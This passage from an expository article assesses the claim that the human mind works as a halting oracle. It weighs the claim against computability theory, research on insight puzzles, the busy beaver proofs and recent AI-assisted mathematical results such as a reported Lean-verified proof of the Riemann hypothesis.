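4. A designer can therefore only build a detector weaker than the designer's own.

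In *Programmer*, an excerpt from the chapter, Ewert (2024) concludes from this that AI will never match people and that there will be no singularity, in which AI systems build ever more intelligent successors. Ewert also concludes that natural selection can't have produced the human mind, which must ultimately come from a non-computational intelligence "for whom the halting problem is no obstacle". Ewert's model therefore requires an oracle in the mind's creator, though it has none in the human mind.

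Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* (2025) reports that Ewert acknowledges the halting proof is widely accepted but his inference from it is new. That inference fails because building a detector doesn't require confirming that it is correct. A formal system can serve as a detector if a program searches it for proofs that other programs never halt. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic can't prove that the search for a contradiction within it will never halt. Yet a short program can add that statement to the system as a new axiom. If the old system proved only truths, the new one does too, and it settles a halting question that the old one could not. The old system can't prove that the new one is correct, but a mechanical procedure has still produced a stronger detector. Trial and error can also produce one, though any particular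 attempt may fail.

Ewert agrees with his host's suggestion that a singularity would refute the argument. He also says that the arrival of ChatGPT after he wrote the chapter fits his prediction that AI will keep getting closer to human ability. This is weak support, because people who expect AI to overtake humans predict the same progress and disagree with Ewert only about whether AI will stop short of human ability.

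### Reception

Evolution News, which the Discovery Institute publishes, reviewed the book containing Bartlett's chapter in April 2014. A blog post published that June, *New Book Ties Engineering to Philosophy* (2014), highly recommends the book as an introduction for readers who, like the reviewer, know little about engineering. The post discusses Alexander Sich's chapter, which criticises intelligent design as science, and complains that the book lacks publication details, but it doesn't mention Bartlett's chapter.

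Most of the later references to the chapter come from Bartlett and Holloway. Bartlett cited it in his 2017 essay and his 2019 article, and the two cited it together in 2016. Holloway also cited it in his 2019 article, where he argued that if the mind were a halting oracle, this would explain programmers' skill. They are close colleagues. When the Blyth Institute launched the journal *Communications of the Blyth Institute*, Holloway was its managing editor and Bartlett its associate editor, according to Mind Matters' *The Human Mind from a Computer Science Perspective* (2018). The first issue included Holloway's articles on creativity and on the logical possibility of halting oracles.

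*High Dimensional Human Guided Machine Learning* (Holloway and Marks, 2016) reports an experiment on a related subject but does not cite the chapter. Holloway and Marks paid online workers to draw boxes around groups of points on scatterplots, then trained a standard learning program on the results. On one of five datasets, this was half a percentage point more accurate than training the program directly on the data, and on the other four it was three to seven points less accurate. Sorting data points is a computable task, so a better result would not have been evidence for an oracle, but the experiment shows that Holloway was already comparing people with algorithms.

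Searches for the chapter's title on the web, in the preprint archive arXiv and in the medical database PubMed found no citations by researchers in cognitive science or computability theory, though the searches could have missed some, particularly in books. Specialists may never have come across a chapter from a small press, so the lack of citations doesn't show that they rejected its argument.

Researchers in those fields do discuss the same questions. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a 2024 paper, reports the general assumption that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a Turing machine can. This is a minimum for human ability, which a mind with an oracle would also meet. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, from 2026, states that Turing's oracle "cannot be built". Holloway could accept that, since he doesn't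 think the oracle is a machine.

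## Whether the model can be tested, and what the evidence shows

### Why a finite record can't prove an oracle

Even if someone answered a million halting questions without a mistake, this would not prove that the person had an oracle, because a program could give the same answers by looking them up in a finite table. Such a table could hold any record of answers that people will ever produce.

The program can be much smaller than the table. To work out which programs in a list of a million halt, it needs only the number that halt, which fits in 20 bits. It can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest will never halt. This may be extremely slow, because one of the programs might run for longer than the age of the universe before it halts. A fair test of an oracle would therefore have to measure speed as well as accuracy.

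Bartlett's defenders can reasonably reply that an observer could infer an oracle if that were the best explanation of a person's answers, an argument Holloway hints at. Physicists accept laws that cover infinitely many cases on the basis of finitely many measurements, because the laws explain the measurements better than coincidence does. A table could reproduce the person's answers, but how the right answers got into the table would still need explaining.

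To make this inference, an investigator would need to choose the questions in advance, limit the time, and count wrong answers and refusals as well as successes. People would then have to do reliably better than any program that could plausibly fit in a brain. Such a program could be very large, since the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, and one bit for each would fill about 12 terabytes. Nobody can check every program of that size, so the failure of the best known program is only weak evidence about the others.

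Scoring the answers is also difficult. Only a proof can confirm an answer of "never halts", and if one exists under the accepted axioms, a proof search would find it too. If none exists, nobody can be sure the person was right. The evidence would have to be indirect, such as a long series of quick answers that later proofs confirmed.

In *Beyond Physics? On the Prospects of Finding a Meaningful Oracle* (2014), published the same year as Bartlett's chapter, the physicist Taner Edis and the philosopher Maarten Boudry examine how to judge a candidate oracle. They are responding to claims, including those of intelligent design, that no physical explanation could ever account for some phenomena. They define physicalism as the view that combinations of rules and chance best explain all available data. An oracle that produced certain kinds of uncomputable output would refute this view. Uncomputable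 output alone would not be enough, because an endless series of coin tosses is almost certainly uncomputable too.

Edis and Boudry find no easy way to tell whether a candidate is a real oracle. They conclude that physicalism in their sense is very likely correct, because nobody has a plausible candidate. This is a judgement about the evidence, so a good enough record of human answers could in principle overturn it. Their definition of physicalism, like the one Bartlett attacks, would exclude Copeland's uncomputable brain process even if it took place entirely in ordinary matter.

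### Insight problems

People sometimes solve a problem suddenly after making no apparent progress, and the answer can seem to come from elsewhere. Psychologists study this with insight problems, puzzles that people usually fail to solve until they see them differently.

One of them is the domino puzzle discussed earlier, in which a chessboard is missing two opposite corners. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon used it in *In Search of Insight* (1990). Some participants saw a blank grid, while others saw boards that drew attention to the two kinds of square, for example by labelling neighbouring squares "bread" and "butter". People with the labelled boards tended to solve the puzzle sooner. One graduate student worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. Kaplan and Simon explained insight as a search among different ways of representing a problem, guided by the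 features people notice.

In 2001, James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed a more detailed model for the nine-dot problem, in which the task is to draw four straight lines through all nine dots in a square grid without lifting the pen. In their model, people choose lines that cross off as many dots as possible, and look for another approach only when they fall behind the rate needed to finish in four lines. Drawing around the edge of the square crosses off three dots, then two, then two, which keeps up with that rate until the last line, when two dots remain and only one can be reached. People therefore have little reason to try lines that extend beyond the square, as the solution requires. The model explains why the puzzle is hard without any uncomputable step.

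These models cover particular puzzles, and there is still no general theory. In a 2012 review, William Batchelder and Gregory Alexander judged that formal theories of insight were considerably weaker than those of memory, decision-making or perception. A process can lack a good theory because it is complicated or hard to observe, so this weakness doesn't establish Bartlett's model, even if it could make the model seem attractive. To show that insight is uncomputable, someone would need an argument that no program could behave as people do, beyond the fact that no one has yet written a good one.

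The puzzles have computable solutions. A defender of the model could say that the labels "bread" and "butter" help people consult the oracle, but the model doesn't predict which hints will work or how long people will take. The representation-search account at least predicts that hints pointing to the relevant feature will help.

### Busy beavers

The collaboration that proved the five-state busy beaver record is the closest thing to a direct test of people and programs on halting questions. Its participants had to determine whether each five-state machine ever halts.

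There are almost 17 trillion machines of this size, but most are copies of one another under different names or differ only in instructions that they never reach. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* how the project reduced them to 181,385,789. The participants wrote programs called deciders, each of which returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". If one decider returns "unknown", the machine goes on to the next.

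Most of the deciders look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, includes none in which it halts, and that the machine can never leave. If a decider finds such a set, the machine can never halt, even if nobody knows exactly what it will do.

The deciders settled all but 13 of the machines, leaving about one in 14 million. People wrote a separate proof for each of the 13. One of them, Skelet #1, runs chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it falls into a repeating pattern. Every attempt to fit another, Skelet #17, into a known category had failed before Xu (2024) proved, in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, that it never halts.

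If people use an oracle on halting questions, these 13 machines are a natural place to look for it, but they took a long time to settle. The programmer Georgi Georgiev published a program in 2003 that left 43 machines undecided, and all 13 were either among those or among the machines he claimed to have solved by hand. An anonymous contributor completed the full proof in 2024 by combining the project's work with new deciders and checking everything with the proof assistant Coq.

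The proof also contains no new axiom of the kind Bartlett's argument needs. Its only axiom beyond Coq's basic logic is that two functions are equal if they give the same value for every input. Mathematicians widely accept this axiom, and Blanchard and colleagues note that a more complicated proof could have avoided it. As with the dominoes, an exhaustive search through proofs would therefore have settled all 13 machines eventually, though far more slowly than people did.

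People also now have a very short program that decides whether any five-state machine halts. It runs the machine for the record time of 47,176,870 steps and outputs "never halts" if the machine is still running. The program depends on that number, which took decades to establish, but anyone who has the number can use it without understanding how the machines behave.

The six-state case is still unsolved. Of about 33 billion machines, about 1,214 remained undecided when the 2025 paper was written, even after about 2,000 individual proofs. In June 2025 a contributor found a new record-holder, whose number of steps is too large to physically write out in standard notation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025).

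A greater obstacle is a machine called Antihydra. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, finding the six-state value requires solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture, a famously difficult question about a simple rule for generating numbers. Antihydra's sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Each even number *x* is followed by 3*x*/2, and each odd *x* by (3*x* − 1)/2. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

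If odd and even numbers occur as randomly as heads and tails, the chance that this will ever happen is less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million. People who have studied Antihydra are therefore confident that it never halts, but they can't prove it. A program can do the same probability calculation, so their confidence isn't evidence of an oracle. It could also be wrong, because poor probabilistic models have predicted with certainty that machines would halt when they never do.

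People have not determined whether the Turing machine Antihydra halts. This counts against the idea that humans have a full halting oracle, but not against Holloway's partial one. Success or failure on a particular machine cannot test the partial version until someone specifies which questions the oracle covers.

Experts have also misjudged which of the project's questions are out of reach. In 1963 Tibor Radó, who invented the busy beaver problem, called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a solution 20 years later, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard and colleagues, aware of this record, predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value.

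### Tasks that computers used to find hard

In a 2017 essay, Bartlett and Holloway named labelling images, tagging parts of speech and transcribing audio as tasks that are easy for a child but too hard for supercomputers. Computers were already doing well on standard tests of all three.

In 2015 a Microsoft team reported that its program got 4.9% of images wrong in ImageNet, a test with a thousand categories and five guesses per image. The usual estimate for a trained person was 5.1%. In 2016 another Microsoft team reported that its system got 5.8% of words wrong in recorded telephone conversations, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. Programs had been tagging about 97% of words in newspaper text correctly for years, and some of the remaining errors came from inconsistencies in the human labels used for scoring.

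These tests used fairly narrow material, and computers still did worse than people with noisy recordings or unusual pictures. But phones now routinely transcribe speech and identify what is in a photograph. The three tasks were hard for earlier programs because nobody had found good enough methods, not because they were uncomputable.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other AI proofs

Famous open problems might seem better evidence for an oracle, because generations of mathematicians have failed to find a method for solving them. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the count of prime numbers follows a simple formula. Like Goldbach's conjecture, the hypothesis can be restated as a halting question. Researchers have built a Turing machine with 744 states that runs for ever if and only if the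 hypothesis is true.

That machine never halts. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

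Alpöge's own account, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives both Alpöge and Claude important roles. Alpöge had them work on combining two ideas from a simplified setting, and guided the work to a situation in the real problem where the same combination might succeed. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, Claude suggested how long to make the argument's chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge expected this choice to astonish other mathematicians.

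In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) stresses that the proof took months of expert human guidance and argues that current AI could not have found it alone. A defender of Bartlett's model could agree and attribute the crucial steps to Alpöge's oracle. The proof therefore does not clearly test what a program can do without a person.

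Other results involved much less guidance. Claude had earlier improved a known result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, without settling the Riemann Hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas that failed and assigned the checking to 60 other copies of itself. According to Scientific American, the people overseeing it did little more than encourage it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt.

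One of OpenAI's results bears on the idea that computers only search while people find new approaches. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four colours are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI's system proved that five are not enough either. The computer scientist Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the system did this by finding a larger network.

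It had instead shown that any five-colour colouring could be turned into a more orderly kind, and that no colouring of that kind exists. Mathematicians had studied related colourings before, but the system used them in a new way to rule out all five-colour solutions. Gasarch describes this as a clear case of search reaching its limits and the AI finding a new approach.

AI models run on ordinary digital computers, so a Turing machine can simulate them. If such a model can solve problems that defeated experts for decades, then solving such problems is not a sign of an oracle. This holds even though the models learned from human writing, because the writing is a finite body of data and a program that contains it is still a program. An oracle might have helped the models indirectly if people needed one to produce that writing, but that would need separate evidence.

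The results don't show that people lack an oracle, because a person could use one to reach an answer that a computer finds by other means. The results also don't test the claim that people can find new axioms, because Lean accepted the Riemann proof using axioms that mathematicians already use.

A better test would be a question that the accepted axioms can't answer, such as whether a particular 748-state machine ever halts. The machine searches for a contradiction in standard set theory and halts if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, its own axioms can't prove that the machine runs for ever. Most mathematicians still believe that it does, partly because a century of heavy use has turned up no contradiction. A program could form the same expectation from the same history and adopt it as an axiom. People's belief would be evidence for an oracle only if it were more reliable than this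 experience can explain, and nobody has shown that it is.
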